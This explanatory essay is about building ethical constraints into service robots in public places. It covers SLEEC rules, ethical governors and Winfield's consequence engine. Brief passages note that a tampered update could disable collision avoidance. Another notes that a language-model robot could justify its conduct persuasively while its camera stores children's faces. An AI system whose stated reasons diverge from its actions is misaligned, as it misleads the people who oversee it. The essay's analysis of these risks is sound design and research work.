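# Building ethical constraints into service robots that work among the public

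## Service robots in public places and what constrains them

ISO 8373:2021, the international standard for robotics vocabulary, defines a service robot as a robot that performs useful tasks for people or equipment. It defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some autonomy to move about, handle things or position them. Service robots now greet visitors at reception desks, guide people through museums, carry parcels along pavements, patrol car parks and bring dishes to restaurant tables. A public-facing service robot works where untrained members of the public come near it.

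The robotics industry's categories do not quite match the group of robots that work among the public. *World Robotics* (2025), the market report of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), separates consumer robots, which a layperson can set up and run safely, from professional robots, which need a trained operator. Delivery robots and robots that clean public places are professional. However, only the operator needs training, so a professional robot such as a floor scrubber can spend its whole working day among shoppers who know nothing about it.

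Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but it is harder to say how many of them meet the public. Transport and logistics took 117,500, and IFR's *Weltweiter Boom bei Service-Robotern* (2025) reported that the most important class of transport robot in 2024 worked indoors, away from public traffic. Hospitality robots are a better guide to public use. Suppliers sold more than 42,000 of them in 2024, mostly mobile assistants that give information, do small jobs at reception or promote goods in shopping centres. Search, rescue and security robots came to only 3,100, three-quarters of them for security work. IFR includes remote-controlled machines in that group, so a person may be controlling a patrolling "robot". People may also be controlling many of the roughly 7,000 full-size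 humanoids sold in 2025. All these numbers give only a rough scale, because they come from samples of suppliers (238 for 2025), and IFR strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's.

### A museum is not a factory

ISO's draft standard *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2026), which covers requirements common to industrial and service robots, distinguishes their settings by public access. Industrial environments are workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, whereas service robots may meet people of any age or ability. A factory can therefore address much of its safety problem by fencing off robots and training workers. Factories still use barriers with the newest robots. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier* describes humanoids from the Oregon company Agility working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts plant.

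A wheeled guide robot in a city museum greets visitors, answers questions and leads people to the rooms they ask for. The museum is the deployer, the organisation that puts the robot to work in a place. A visitor who asks the robot the way is its user. A bystander is anyone near the robot who is neither its user nor its operator and has agreed to nothing. These roles can change quickly. A father who asks for the dinosaurs is a user, while his daughter, standing next to him in full view of the camera, is a bystander. He becomes a bystander too when he walks away.

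People who encounter service robots in public places have had no safety briefing. Children run at the robot or climb on it. A school party can fill a doorway in seconds and leave the robot no free floor to retreat to. Restaurants are even more cramped, and the robot incident at a Haidilao hotpot restaurant happened among diners. A sign at a museum entrance lets some adults in some places choose to avoid the robot, but a small child can't make that choice, nor can someone who needs the pavement a delivery robot is using. Even people who choose to enter a room with a robot haven't agreed to everything it might do there. Someone therefore has to set limits on the robot for people who had no chance to negotiate them.

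Standards bodies have been slow to address robots in public places. Oruma et al. (2023) reviewed the literature on social robots in these places and found that the existing safety standards, written for industrial robots, need revising for them. The main standard for robots outside industry, ISO 13482, dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, also covers commercial uses and had reached the approval phase by mid-2026. It bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots, which leaves out much of what could go wrong in the museum.

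### From the sensors to the cloud

Suppose the museum forbids its guide robot to block a wheelchair user, record a child, or reveal one visitor's question to another. Whether the robot keeps to these limits depends on software that several organisations have written.

| Layer | Its job in the museum robot | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and firmware | Turns light, sound and distance into data | Component makers, manufacturer |
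| Operating system and middleware | Runs the programs and passes messages between them | Open-source projects, with changes by the manufacturer |
| Perception | Finds people, wheelchairs, doors and speech in the data | Manufacturer, often with a model from an AI provider |
| Planning | Selects a route, a stopping place or a next step | Manufacturer, sometimes an AI provider |
| Control | Converts the plan into movements of wheels and arms | Manufacturer |
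| Dialogue and cloud services | Interprets questions, composes answers, stores logs, delivers updates | AI model provider, cloud host, manufacturer |
| Site settings | Holds the floor map, closed rooms, opening hours and greetings | Integrator, deployer |

The integrator is the company that fits a bought robot to a particular building by drawing the map, connecting the lifts and testing the routes. Vendor software is any software the robot needs that another company writes, controls or hosts. For the museum, this covers nearly every row of the table, and its own staff may control little beyond the last row.

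Suppose a visitor in a wheelchair approaches a doorway where a robot is waiting. The robot's laser scanner measures distances, which the perception software groups into one object moving towards the door. With help from the camera, the software labels the object a wheelchair. The planner then compares possible stopping places and selects one to the side of the door, and the control software drives the wheels there. If the perception software labels the wheelchair a luggage trolley instead, the robot will still be in the way even if every later step works as intended.

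Some requests to a museum robot must stay private, such as when a visitor asks for a quiet room to inject insulin. The robot sends the audio to a cloud service, an AI model composes the answer, and a log of the exchange may remain on a server. Whether the next visitor can get the robot to repeat any of it depends on how the dialogue software separates conversations, which nobody on the museum floor can see.

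These layers also leave openings for attackers. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, point out that humanoids depend on Linux, Robot Operating System middleware and over-the-air updates, and so have weaknesses that the usual models of machine security do not fully address. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025), a review from the University of Szeged, warns that an attacker who tampers with an update could disable collision avoidance. A legitimate update can also change the robot's behaviour after the museum has finished testing it.

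### Ethical constraints and their neighbours

An ethical constraint is a limit on how the robot may pursue its task, set for the sake of the people affected. The museum's three limits all fit this definition. People often confuse ethical constraints with three similar things.

A safety function is a mechanism that prevents physical injury, whatever the robot's task. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* lists the four modes that a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, sets out for robots working beside people: the robot stops and stays still under monitoring, a person guides it by hand, it keeps its speed and distance within limits, or it keeps its force within limits on contact. Stopping is the usual safe state of a wheeled robot, and a guide robot that has stopped in a doorway meets any limit on speed or force because it is still and touching nobody. But if it keeps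 a wheelchair user from getting through, it violates an ethical constraint by staying there.

Some robots cannot avoid injuring people in every task, even when physical injury is the only harm considered. An emergency stop that cuts the motors works well on wheeled robots, but a full-size biped that loses power can fall onto the person the stop was supposed to protect, as a safety engineer quoted by Humanoid.guide explains. Engineers are working on humanoids that can stop quickly without falling.

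A task goal defines what counts as success, and a constraint limits how the robot may achieve it. A museum guide robot, for example, may have the goal of leading a visitor to the dinosaurs and the constraint of not blocking a doorway that a wheelchair user needs. The constraint should still apply when the visitor cancels the tour and the robot heads back to its charger. Designers can blur this distinction by turning the constraint into one more quantity to optimise, such as a small penalty for each second of blocking. The robot will then block the doorway whenever doing so shortens its route enough to outweigh the penalty.

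The vendor's terms of use may also forbid the museum to record minors. That clause binds the museum and lets the vendor blame or sue it, but it does not control the camera. The child never signed the contract and probably gets no protection from it during the visit. The clause becomes an ethical constraint on the robot only when somebody builds it in, for instance by having the software blur every face before it stores an image.

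Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, report a common objection that experimental "ethical robots" only extend the range of safe behaviour and should be called "safety plus" instead. They reply with the example of a child who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement while looking at her phone. A passer-by who stops her keeps her safe, but the act is also moral because of the intention behind it. The researchers concede that robots have no intentions, but argue that a robot embodies those of its designers.

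Good intentions cannot distinguish an ethical constraint from a safety function, because the engineer who designed the emergency stop had them as well. The kind of harm is a better way to distinguish them. A robot that tells a stranger about someone's insulin causes no physical injury, and no force limit would prevent the disclosure. Some cases are still mixed, such as a rule to slow down near a frail visitor. The rule prevents injury, like a safety function, but it works only if the software can tell who is frail, and a certified speed limit normally does not depend on such a judgement.

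### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The usual scale for judging how much ethics a robot itself needs to respect such limits comes from the philosopher James Moor. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Every robot in a public place is an ethical-impact agent, including a delivery robot that affects pedestrians only by taking up half the pavement.

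Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Moor's examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft alarm that warns pilots they are too close to the ground. Most of what commercial service robots do for bystanders today is probably of this kind, such as capping their speed, not stopping in front of lifts, and blurring faces by default. The strictest designs remove the robot's ability to do wrong. For example, a guide robot that cannot store video cannot record a child, and an inspector can check this without examining how the robot reasons.

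Explicit ethical agents can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do and resolve conflicts between principles. Moor describes them as acting *from* ethics, while implicit agents act only *according to* it. Explicit agents remain rare. In 2019, Winfield and colleagues knew of five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings, and described the robots as certainly implicit but only "arguably" explicit agents. In one demonstration, which was close to reception work, a robot watched a patient and a healthcare adviser. It intervened with speech and gestures when the patient shouted or got up to leave, or when the adviser proposed a medicine that had caused a reaction before. The robot used an ethical governor, a component that checks a robot's actions and can block them.

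Full ethical agents add consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are Moor's example. No service robot is a serious candidate.

One machine can be several kinds of ethical agent at once, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. He also argues that aiming for merely implicit agents settles for too little. This seems half right for the museum robot. Blurring every face protects children without reasoning about childhood, and erasing each conversation when it ends protects the visitor who asks about insulin. But built-in limits fail in exceptional cases. Suppose a mother has lost her son and asks the robot whether a small boy has just asked it the way to the exit. A robot that has erased everything cannot help her, and one that answers such questions freely will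 also answer a stranger who is looking for the boy. A designer in advance, staff on the spot, or the robot's software must weigh the mother's need against that risk.

Guide robots that run on language models are hard to place on the scale. A model given the museum's three limits in plain English may well cite the right one when it declines a request. Moor's 2007 wording includes a machine that acts "as if it had" general principles, and he suggests judging a robot's competence mainly by the justifications it offers. But a good justification is weak evidence of how the rest of the machine behaves. The dialogue software could explain persuasively why the robot never films children while the camera is storing a child's face.

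### Where the research effort has gone

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* gives some idea of how much attention each of these problems receives. Its two authors searched Web of Science, Scopus and IEEE Xplore for work from 2021 to 2025, found 3,973 records, and kept 121 studies after screening titles, abstracts and full texts. Fifty of the 121 were published in 2025. Physical safety accounted for the most studies, followed by ethical and social questions, with fewer on cybersecurity and on standards.

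Ethics comes second in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, but the work under that heading deals mainly with whether people trust, accept and feel comfortable with robots, and with their worries about privacy. Much less of it deals with limits that a robot's software enforces for bystanders. One of the few technical measures is a banking system built around the humanoid Pepper, which anonymises the people its camera sees but also takes customers' fingerprints.

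A count of papers is also a poor measure of progress. The reviewers read only English-language papers and did not grade their quality, and they note that companies leave much of their safety work unpublished. Their review covers humanoids, whereas most guide and delivery robots have wheels. A large share of papers on physical safety also does not mean that it is handled well. In an earlier review they cite, of experiments in which people and robots work together, more than half of the studies referred to no safety standard and a quarter reported no explicit safety measures.

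## Turning ethical principles into written rules

To make a museum's guide robot respect privacy, someone has to work out when the robot should not pick up a voice, save a recording or speak a sentence. Ethical principles are plentiful, but there is less sign of them being put into practice. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) lists ten sets of principles for robots and AI that had appeared by December 2017, seven of them in that year, but reports little evidence of good practice to go with them.

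### From a principle to a default response

Designers can start from what might go wrong. BS 8611, a guide that the British Standards Institution published in 2016, helps them identify ethical hazards (possible sources of ethical harm), then assess and reduce the risks. Winfield and Jirotka think it may be the world's first ethical standard for robots. Its societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, addiction, unemployment, and threats to privacy and confidentiality. A museum using this list would probably ask what happens to a visitor's question about insulin. But BS 8611 is guidance, not a code of practice, so designers still have to decide what their robot should do about each hazard.

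In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) at the University of York present a method for turning ethical principles into written rules, which they call SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Their example is a robot, still under development, that helps people dress at home. It has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen, a link to a remote support team and control of the lights and curtains. Its user wears a smartwatch.

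The method begins with a deliberately broad list of principles. The York team takes seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and not harming others, and adds more from law, professional codes and guidelines such as BS 8611. The team does not rank them in advance, because it thinks a principle's importance depends on where the robot works. The team then looks for proxies, which are forms of a principle concrete enough to act on. Consent is a proxy for autonomy, people's capacity to make their own decisions. In the dressing example, the proxies for privacy are that nobody should see the user undressed and that the robot should handle personal data properly.

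Next, engineers list what the robot can do. Users, carers, lawyers and other stakeholders then ask how each capability could affect each proxy. Opening the curtains or making a video call to the support team, for example, could let someone see the user undressed. One early rule therefore has the robot call by video when a distressed user is fully dressed. Hardware matters too, since an infrared motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera doing the same job. A rule about emotions is useless on a robot that cannot recognise them, although the exercise may persuade the engineers to add that capability.

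The stakeholders can write a default response wherever a capability affects a proxy. For instance, when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them, because this respects the user's autonomy.

A single principle can produce several kinds of rules. Townsend and colleagues illustrate this with dignity in adult care. A robot can address people by their preferred title (social), keep their sensitive information confidential (legal), let them make their own tea if they want to (ethical), leave doors open so that they can move around (empathetic) and help them put on religious dress (cultural). The kind of rule matters because breaking a social rule may cause embarrassment, whereas breaking a legal one may lead to a lawsuit.

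### Adding exceptions

When an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, doing so would respect the user's autonomy but compromise their privacy. Townsend and colleagues have the stakeholders judge which principle matters more in that situation, and in their example it is privacy. They then add a hedge clause, an exception that replaces the default response when its condition holds. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

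The team then asks the same questions about the longer rule. A user whose robot refuses an order may become highly distressed, which is a psychological harm. The team therefore adds another hedge clause that has the robot open the curtains anyway if the undressed user is highly distressed. It records that this clause helps autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy.

Many people would make the opposite choice. Someone in acute distress may judge poorly whether the neighbours should see them naked, and a human carer would probably fetch a dressing gown first. The method cannot show who is right. Townsend and colleagues accept that applying a principle always takes judgement and that some disagreements may never be resolved. The method is useful because it produces a written decision, with reasons, that other people can find and dispute.

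The list of exceptions has no natural end either. For example, the curtains could open safely at night if the lights were off. The York team suggests stopping when another round would not increase confidence in the rule. It also says that no set of rules could capture everything privacy means.

The method partly resolves the museum case in which a mother who has lost her son asks whether the robot has seen him. By default, the robot declines to tell one visitor what another has asked. A hedge clause could make it call staff when someone reports a missing child, while still declining to answer. They can then judge whether the woman is the boy's mother, which the robot cannot do.

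### What "unless" means

Written out with two hedge clauses, a SLEEC rule has this form:

> IF C0 THEN O0
> UNLESS C1 IN WHICH CASE O1
> UNLESS C2 IN WHICH CASE O2

Each C is usually a condition that the robot can sense, and each O is an obligation to act. "Unless" on its own leaves open what happens in the exceptional case. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) uses the example "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". If Ana is not in Rome, she attends. The sentence seems to imply that she stays away if she is in Rome, but the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may then attend remotely. Adding "in which case" specifies what happens in the exceptional case, so "X unless Y in which case Z" means that X holds if Y is false, and Z holds if Y is true.

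When a rule has several hedge clauses, Troquard and colleagues nest each one inside the one before it. The rule above then breaks down into three simple ones:

- If C0 holds and C1 does not, do O0.
- If C0 and C1 hold and C2 does not, do O1.
- If C0, C1 and C2 all hold, do O2.

A later hedge clause overrides the earlier ones, but only when all the earlier conditions hold too. In a footnote, the researchers give another way to bracket the rule, in which the last hedge clause would apply whenever C0 and its own condition held, regardless of the conditions in between. The curtain rule behaves identically under both versions because its last response, opening the curtains, is the same as its default. The versions can produce different behavior when a rule's last response differs from its default.

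*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) adopts the nested version and adds two features. A rule can have a scope, such as mealtime or training time, and applies only within it. An obligation can also have a time limit. AFTER delays an action, WITHIN sets a deadline, and OTHERWISE names a fallback. Under one mealtime rule, for example, the robot has five minutes to wake a sleeping patient gently and must alert the nurse if it fails. The team's prototype on a real humanoid robot does not yet implement these time limits.

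Someone also has to check whether two rules can require incompatible actions. A computer does not automatically treat "open the door" and "close the door" as incompatible, so De Sanctis and colleagues state explicitly that the robot must never have both obligations at once, then run the rules on many inputs to look for violations. Such checks can become slow. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules entails a given obligation is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every set. This is unlikely to be a problem for a museum with a dozen short rules.

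### A patient who stops exercising

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote their rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it helps diabetic patients keep to a diet and an exercise programme. Separate software monitors the robot and enforces the rules. The rule they call S2 applies during training and, in slightly simplified wording, runs as follows:

> IF the patient is not exercising THEN show the next exercise after one minute
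> UNLESS the patient did too few repetitions IN WHICH CASE encourage the patient
> UNLESS the robot has already encouraged the patient IN WHICH CASE ask on the screen how to continue
> UNLESS the exercises have caused a physical problem IN WHICH CASE announce that the session is suspended AND alert the nurse

Suppose the programme calls for ten knee bends and a patient stops after six. The table compares the nested version, which the team uses, with the alternative from the footnote.

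| Patient's situation after six of ten knee bends | Nested version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|
| No pain, no encouragement yet | Encourage | Encourage |
| No pain, robot has already encouraged | Ask on the screen | Ask on the screen |
| Knee pain, no encouragement yet | Encourage | Suspend the session and alert the nurse |

In the last case, the robot urges a patient with a painful knee to carry on. It has detected the physical problem, but the clause about the nurse takes effect only after the robot has given encouragement. A patient who completes all ten knee bends in pain fares no better. The condition about too few repetitions is false, so the robot shows the next exercise one minute later.

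De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order deliberately so that the robot would respond in proportion to the situation. They argue that encouraging the patient first avoids needless interruptions and helps to distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem. But the order makes a difference only when the robot has already detected a physical problem, and by then it does not need to use encouragement to find the cause. When the robot does not yet know why the patient has stopped, encouraging them first is sensible, but the condition about a physical problem is false, so the robot would do this under either version.

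The team acknowledges that patients may have severe physical problems, and leaves these to the robot's ordinary mission software rather than the SLEEC rules. That could protect a patient who collapses. But someone reading the rules then cannot tell what the robot would do in the most dangerous cases, or how painful a knee must be to count as severe. S2 does not apply while the patient is still exercising, and none of the team's nine rules would alert a nurse to pain during an exercise.

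Switching to the alternative version would fix the case of the painful knee but could cause another problem. A patient who needed encouragement earlier and has now completed a full set would see a question on the screen instead of the next exercise, unless the software cleared its record of encouragement after each set. A safer fix is to add "or has a physical problem" to the two earlier exceptions. All three conditions would then hold for any patient who stops in pain, and the robot would call the nurse. The rule language already allows "or" in a condition.

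The mealtime rule has the same structure, with less worrying results. Its last clause alerts the nurse only if the patient is both at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) and in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat, which at least addresses the low blood sugar.

### What four reviewers changed

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academic experts, one at a time, and revised the rules as they went. They asked the experts whether each rule was correct and would reduce unethical behaviour, whether it matched the right principles and labels, and whether any rules were missing. The experts generally approved of the rules, but their suggestions had substantial effects. One expert helped write a new rule that the robot encourages patients who complain of tiredness during an exercise, unless they prefer to exercise in silence.

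Another reviewer wanted the rule for starting a session to give patients more control, so the team added two companion rules. A patient may want the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot should now ask permission to keep the door open, start the session if the patient agrees, and otherwise close the door and alert the nurse. However, under the last exception in the main rule as printed, the robot does nothing if it has *not* yet asked permission, so it would never ask. This is probably a slip for "if it has already asked", but it was published after four specialists had reviewed the rules, which suggests that reading alone is a poor way to catch errors in nested exceptions.

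The reviewers disagreed most clearly about consent. One rule allows the robot to share a patient's training or medical data with someone who asks for them, unless the patient has not consented or the requester is unauthorised. The team first linked this exception to autonomy because it depends on the patient's choice. One reviewer objected that it expresses a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it preserves autonomy. The team agreed with the first reviewer, and the final version links the exception to privacy and to explaining the refusal.

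The robot refuses the request whether the exception exists to respect the patient's wishes or to meet a legal duty. The exception's wording gives some support to the legal reading, because the robot must turn away an unauthorised person even if the patient has consented. The reason for the exception could still matter when someone revises the rule. A designer who thinks it exists to respect the patient's wishes may let the patient waive it with a spoken "go ahead", whereas a designer who sees a legal duty would first check whether the law allows that.

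De Sanctis and colleagues chose their four reviewers partly for convenience, and all four worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, lawyers and members of the public involved in writing rules. A physiotherapist might have had useful advice on encouraging a patient with a painful knee.

### Decision trees with reasons attached

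Designers can also write such choices down as annotated decision trees, which are branching series of questions that end in actions, with notes giving the reasons. In Telepolis' *Service Robots in Public Spaces*, the machine ethicist Oliver Bendel suggests that these trees can give explicit moral justifications for machines' decisions.

S2 converts easily into a tree. The first question is whether the patient is exercising. If not, the next is whether the patient did enough repetitions, and if not, whether the robot has already given encouragement. The tree reaches the question about physical problems, such as pain, only if it has. A nurse could see at once from the drawing that this question comes too late, which is much harder to spot in a column of "unless" clauses. De Sanctis and colleagues already provide the annotations for such a tree. For example, they mark the clause that alerts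 the nurse as good for dignity and for avoiding harm, but bad for beneficence, the duty to do the patient good, because the exercise stops. The two formats can contain the same decisions, so a team could write SLEEC rules for the software and print trees for the people who have to approve the rules.

### Asking people to consent to a smile

Neither format helps much with informed consent to a robot's social behaviour. A receptionist robot may smile to seem approachable, and a restaurant robot may hesitate before taking a plate to give the diner time to react. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that these cues imitate inner states the robot does not have. People respond to the cues with social instincts they may be unable to suppress, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

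Suppose the museum tries to write a rule anyway. When a visitor approaches, the robot must explain that its smile and gaze are programmed and ask whether to continue. If the visitor has already declined, it must use a blank screen and a flat voice instead. But the robot has to turn to the visitor and speak before it can ask, so the cues may already have influenced them. It can detect a "yes", but not easily whether the visitor has understood. Berzuk and colleagues compare this with medicine, where a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A "yes" is therefore a poor proxy for consent here, though it is a reasonable one for opening the curtains, because everyone knows what that does.

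Understanding may not be enough either. In one experiment that Berzuk and colleagues cite, a robot pressed people to continue a tedious task after the researchers told them they could quit at any time. Almost half protested but kept obeying the robot. In another, a robot that adapted its script to people's cultural backgrounds got them to help it for nearly 30% longer.

These results are weaker evidence against informed consent than they first appear. Berzuk and colleagues note that researchers often script and stage such studies to exaggerate the effect. Some of the obedient participants also said they continued because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected. They were making allowances for a limited machine, not mistaking it for a person. A sceptic could add that people already cope with advertising and persuasive apps. The researchers reply that people react more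 strongly to robots in the same room than to characters on a screen. This is a good reason for extra care, but it does not show that nobody can consent.

Children are a clearer case. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a humanoid robot, and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher in class. That may be a benefit, but a child may also tell such a robot secrets without understanding that it can record them, and the parents may face contract terms they can only accept or reject. In the museum, a father can agree to the robot's smile for himself, but his daughter, standing next to him, responds to it too.

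It is more practical to limit the cues themselves. Berzuk and colleagues point out that the law makes bars take steps to protect their customers, because bars profit from drinking that puts people at risk and lowers their inhibitions. They think companies whose robots lower people's guard should be similarly accountable. The museum could forbid its robot to repeat a refused request, or to share invented "secrets" to get visitors to reveal real ones, a tactic that worked in one of the studies Berzuk and colleagues cite. The robot's software can follow both rules without judging what anyone has understood, and the rules protect the daughter as well as her father. The restaurant robot could still hesitate over the plate. Townsend and colleagues raise the stricter possibility that transparency rules out robots that mimic care altogether. Even with strict limits, the museum is deciding on its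 visitors' behalf, and they still have not consented.

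## Governors that check a robot's actions

One way to apply written rules to a robot's behaviour is to add an ethical governor, a software component that checks the actions the robot is about to take and can block or replace them. For example, the planner in the museum's guide robot might choose a spot directly in front of the lift to wait for a tour group. A governor between the planner and the wheels would check this choice against the museum's limits, reject it, and either request another spot from the planner or substitute one itself.

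Because the governor is separate from the planner, engineers can add it to a robot that already works, and an inspector can examine the governor, or even try to prove properties of it, without following everything the planner does. The governor can also leave most decisions to the robot's usual controller. Robohub's *Ethical robots* outlines a design in which the governor only rules out unsafe actions and the controller chooses from the rest.

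A governor can check only what passes through it. One that checks movements cannot stop a camera from storing a child's face, or a cloud service from logging someone's question about insulin. The museum would need further checks on what the robot says and what data it saves or sends.

### From weapons to Parkinson's disease

Winfield and colleagues credit Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor. Arkin wanted armed robots to obey the laws of war, and he named the governor after the device that keeps a steam engine running within safe bounds. Interviewed by Weng (2017) in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, he describes the ethical governor as a component added to the end of an existing system, where it grants or denies permission to fire.

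The governor checks the robot's actions against prohibitions and obligations. The prohibitions come mostly from the laws of war and forbid, for example, shooting civilians or people who have surrendered, or destroying a church or mosque. The obligations come from the rules for the mission. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation calls for the attack. The governor also estimates the collateral damage and weighs it against the military importance that a person has assigned to the target.

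Arkin thought it impossible to capture all the laws of war, so he encoded only those that mattered for particular tasks, such as clearing a building. He left out machine learning because he feared that a robot would start to generalise its targets in the field. He demonstrated the prototype in simulation and did not intend anyone to deploy it.

A separate component, the ethical adaptor, dealt with attacks that did more damage than the software had predicted. Each such attack raised a quantity that Arkin calls guilt, which made the robot less likely to fire again in similar circumstances, and eventually it would stop firing altogether. A museum robot could use a milder version. If staff repeatedly report that the robot blocks a doorway, its governor could keep it further away, even when the planner predicts that there is room.

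Withholding permission is a reasonable default for a weapon, but a robot in a public place may cause problems by doing nothing, as when it stands still in a doorway that a wheelchair user needs. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, adapted the military design so that the governor could start actions as well as stop them. Their robot sits with a caregiver and a patient who has Parkinson's disease. The disease can take away control of the facial muscles, so the caregiver sees a blank expression and may misjudge what the patient feels. Shim and Arkin think this threatens the patient's dignity. They want the robot to step in whenever either person's dignity is at risk, and otherwise to let the conversation continue.

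The governor uses six rules:

| Situation | How the robot detects it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient yells | Voice stays well above its average from the first few minutes | Say "Let's calm down now" |
| Patient uses foul language | Speech recognition counts offensive words | Same as for yelling |
| Patient interrupts | Speech overlaps the caregiver's and is more than an "uh-huh" | Same as for yelling |
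| Patient is withdrawn | Voice stays below a set level for too long | Ask if the patient feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Patient leaves early | Pressure sensor shows an empty seat for too long | Ask the patient to come back |
| Patient or caregiver is at risk | Situation matches a risk listed in advance, for example from medical records | Warn them and ask them to stop |

If several rules apply at once, the governor follows an order of priority set by experts, with safety first. It then picks at random from the suitable phrases and gestures. It keeps a short record of what it has tried so it does not repeat a response that has just failed.

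Five of the six rules apply only to the patient's behaviour. A caregiver who quietly belittles the patient would trigger none of them, although Shim and Arkin set out to protect the dignity of both. The rules about anger draw on a manual for treating substance abuse rather than Parkinson's disease. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that the robot's responses should not blame patients, and the researchers changed them. Parkinson's often softens the voice, so under the rule about withdrawn patients, the robot could mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk and ask the patient what is wrong.

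Arkin told Weng that the hard part is recognising when someone's dignity is being violated. The robot cannot measure dignity, so it uses loudness and pressure on a seat as proxies. These are much weaker than the proxies the York team uses for privacy and autonomy, because a patient may lose dignity in silence.

In early 2017 Arkin's group was testing the governor with people aged 50 or older and had yet to try it with Parkinson's patients. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* also describes an interview study in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of the robot intervening and discussed whether its responses were appropriate. Viewers can tell designers that a remark sounds patronising, but they are less able to say whether the robot would improve a relationship between two people who see each other every week.

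### The consequence engine

Shim and Arkin's governor responds only to the kinds of trouble that someone has listed in advance. Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory tried to have the robot predict trouble instead. They built a consequence engine, a governor that simulates each possible action and compares the predicted outcomes for people. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe it in a scene where a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground. The engine repeats these steps:

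1. List the actions the robot could take next.
2. Simulate each action for a few seconds ahead, including how the person will move.
3. Score the danger to the robot and to the person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, allow only the actions that are least dangerous for the person.

Winfield and colleagues give these scores for the scene with the hole:

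| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, person falls in |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. The engine rates moving right as the least dangerous action for the person, so the robot does that and deliberately bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

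The rule in step 4 gives people absolute priority over the robot. If the person would fall whatever the robot did, all four of her scores would be 10 and the robot would protect itself, which seems sensible. But if one action lowered her danger from 1 to 0, the robot would have to take it even if doing so would destroy it. A museum would probably want the robot to ignore such small differences.

The choice of scores also matters a great deal. A danger of 4 for a slow collision may be fair for a healthy adult and a light robot. For a frail visitor and a heavy robot, it could be nearer 10, and bumping into her would then not make her safer. *Machine Ethics* similarly argues that a robot needs to perceive both the danger and who is in it, because a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one.

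### One rescue, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One robot had the consequence engine, and another, which could not detect the hole, played the human. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm on each side, in a 220 cm by 180 cm arena. An external camera system tracked the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulations.

The engine restarted every half-second. Its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each round. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. Each action was a move to a point on a grid around the hole and the robot's goal. Because there were so many actions, the researchers replaced the hand-written scores with a formula that favoured moves towards the goal. When the simulation showed someone in danger, another formula more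 strongly favoured moves towards that person.

The robot with the engine first crossed the arena alone and avoided the hole every time. When the "human" joined it and headed straight for the hole, the robot left its route, cut in front of the "human", and then continued to its goal. It succeeded in every run. The "human" was another e-puck that avoided obstacles, so it turned away when the robot approached. A person might turn away too, but could also trip over the robot or step around it and into the hole.

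The team then added a second "human", as far from the hole as the first. Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs. The robot saved one "human" in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in 58% of runs.

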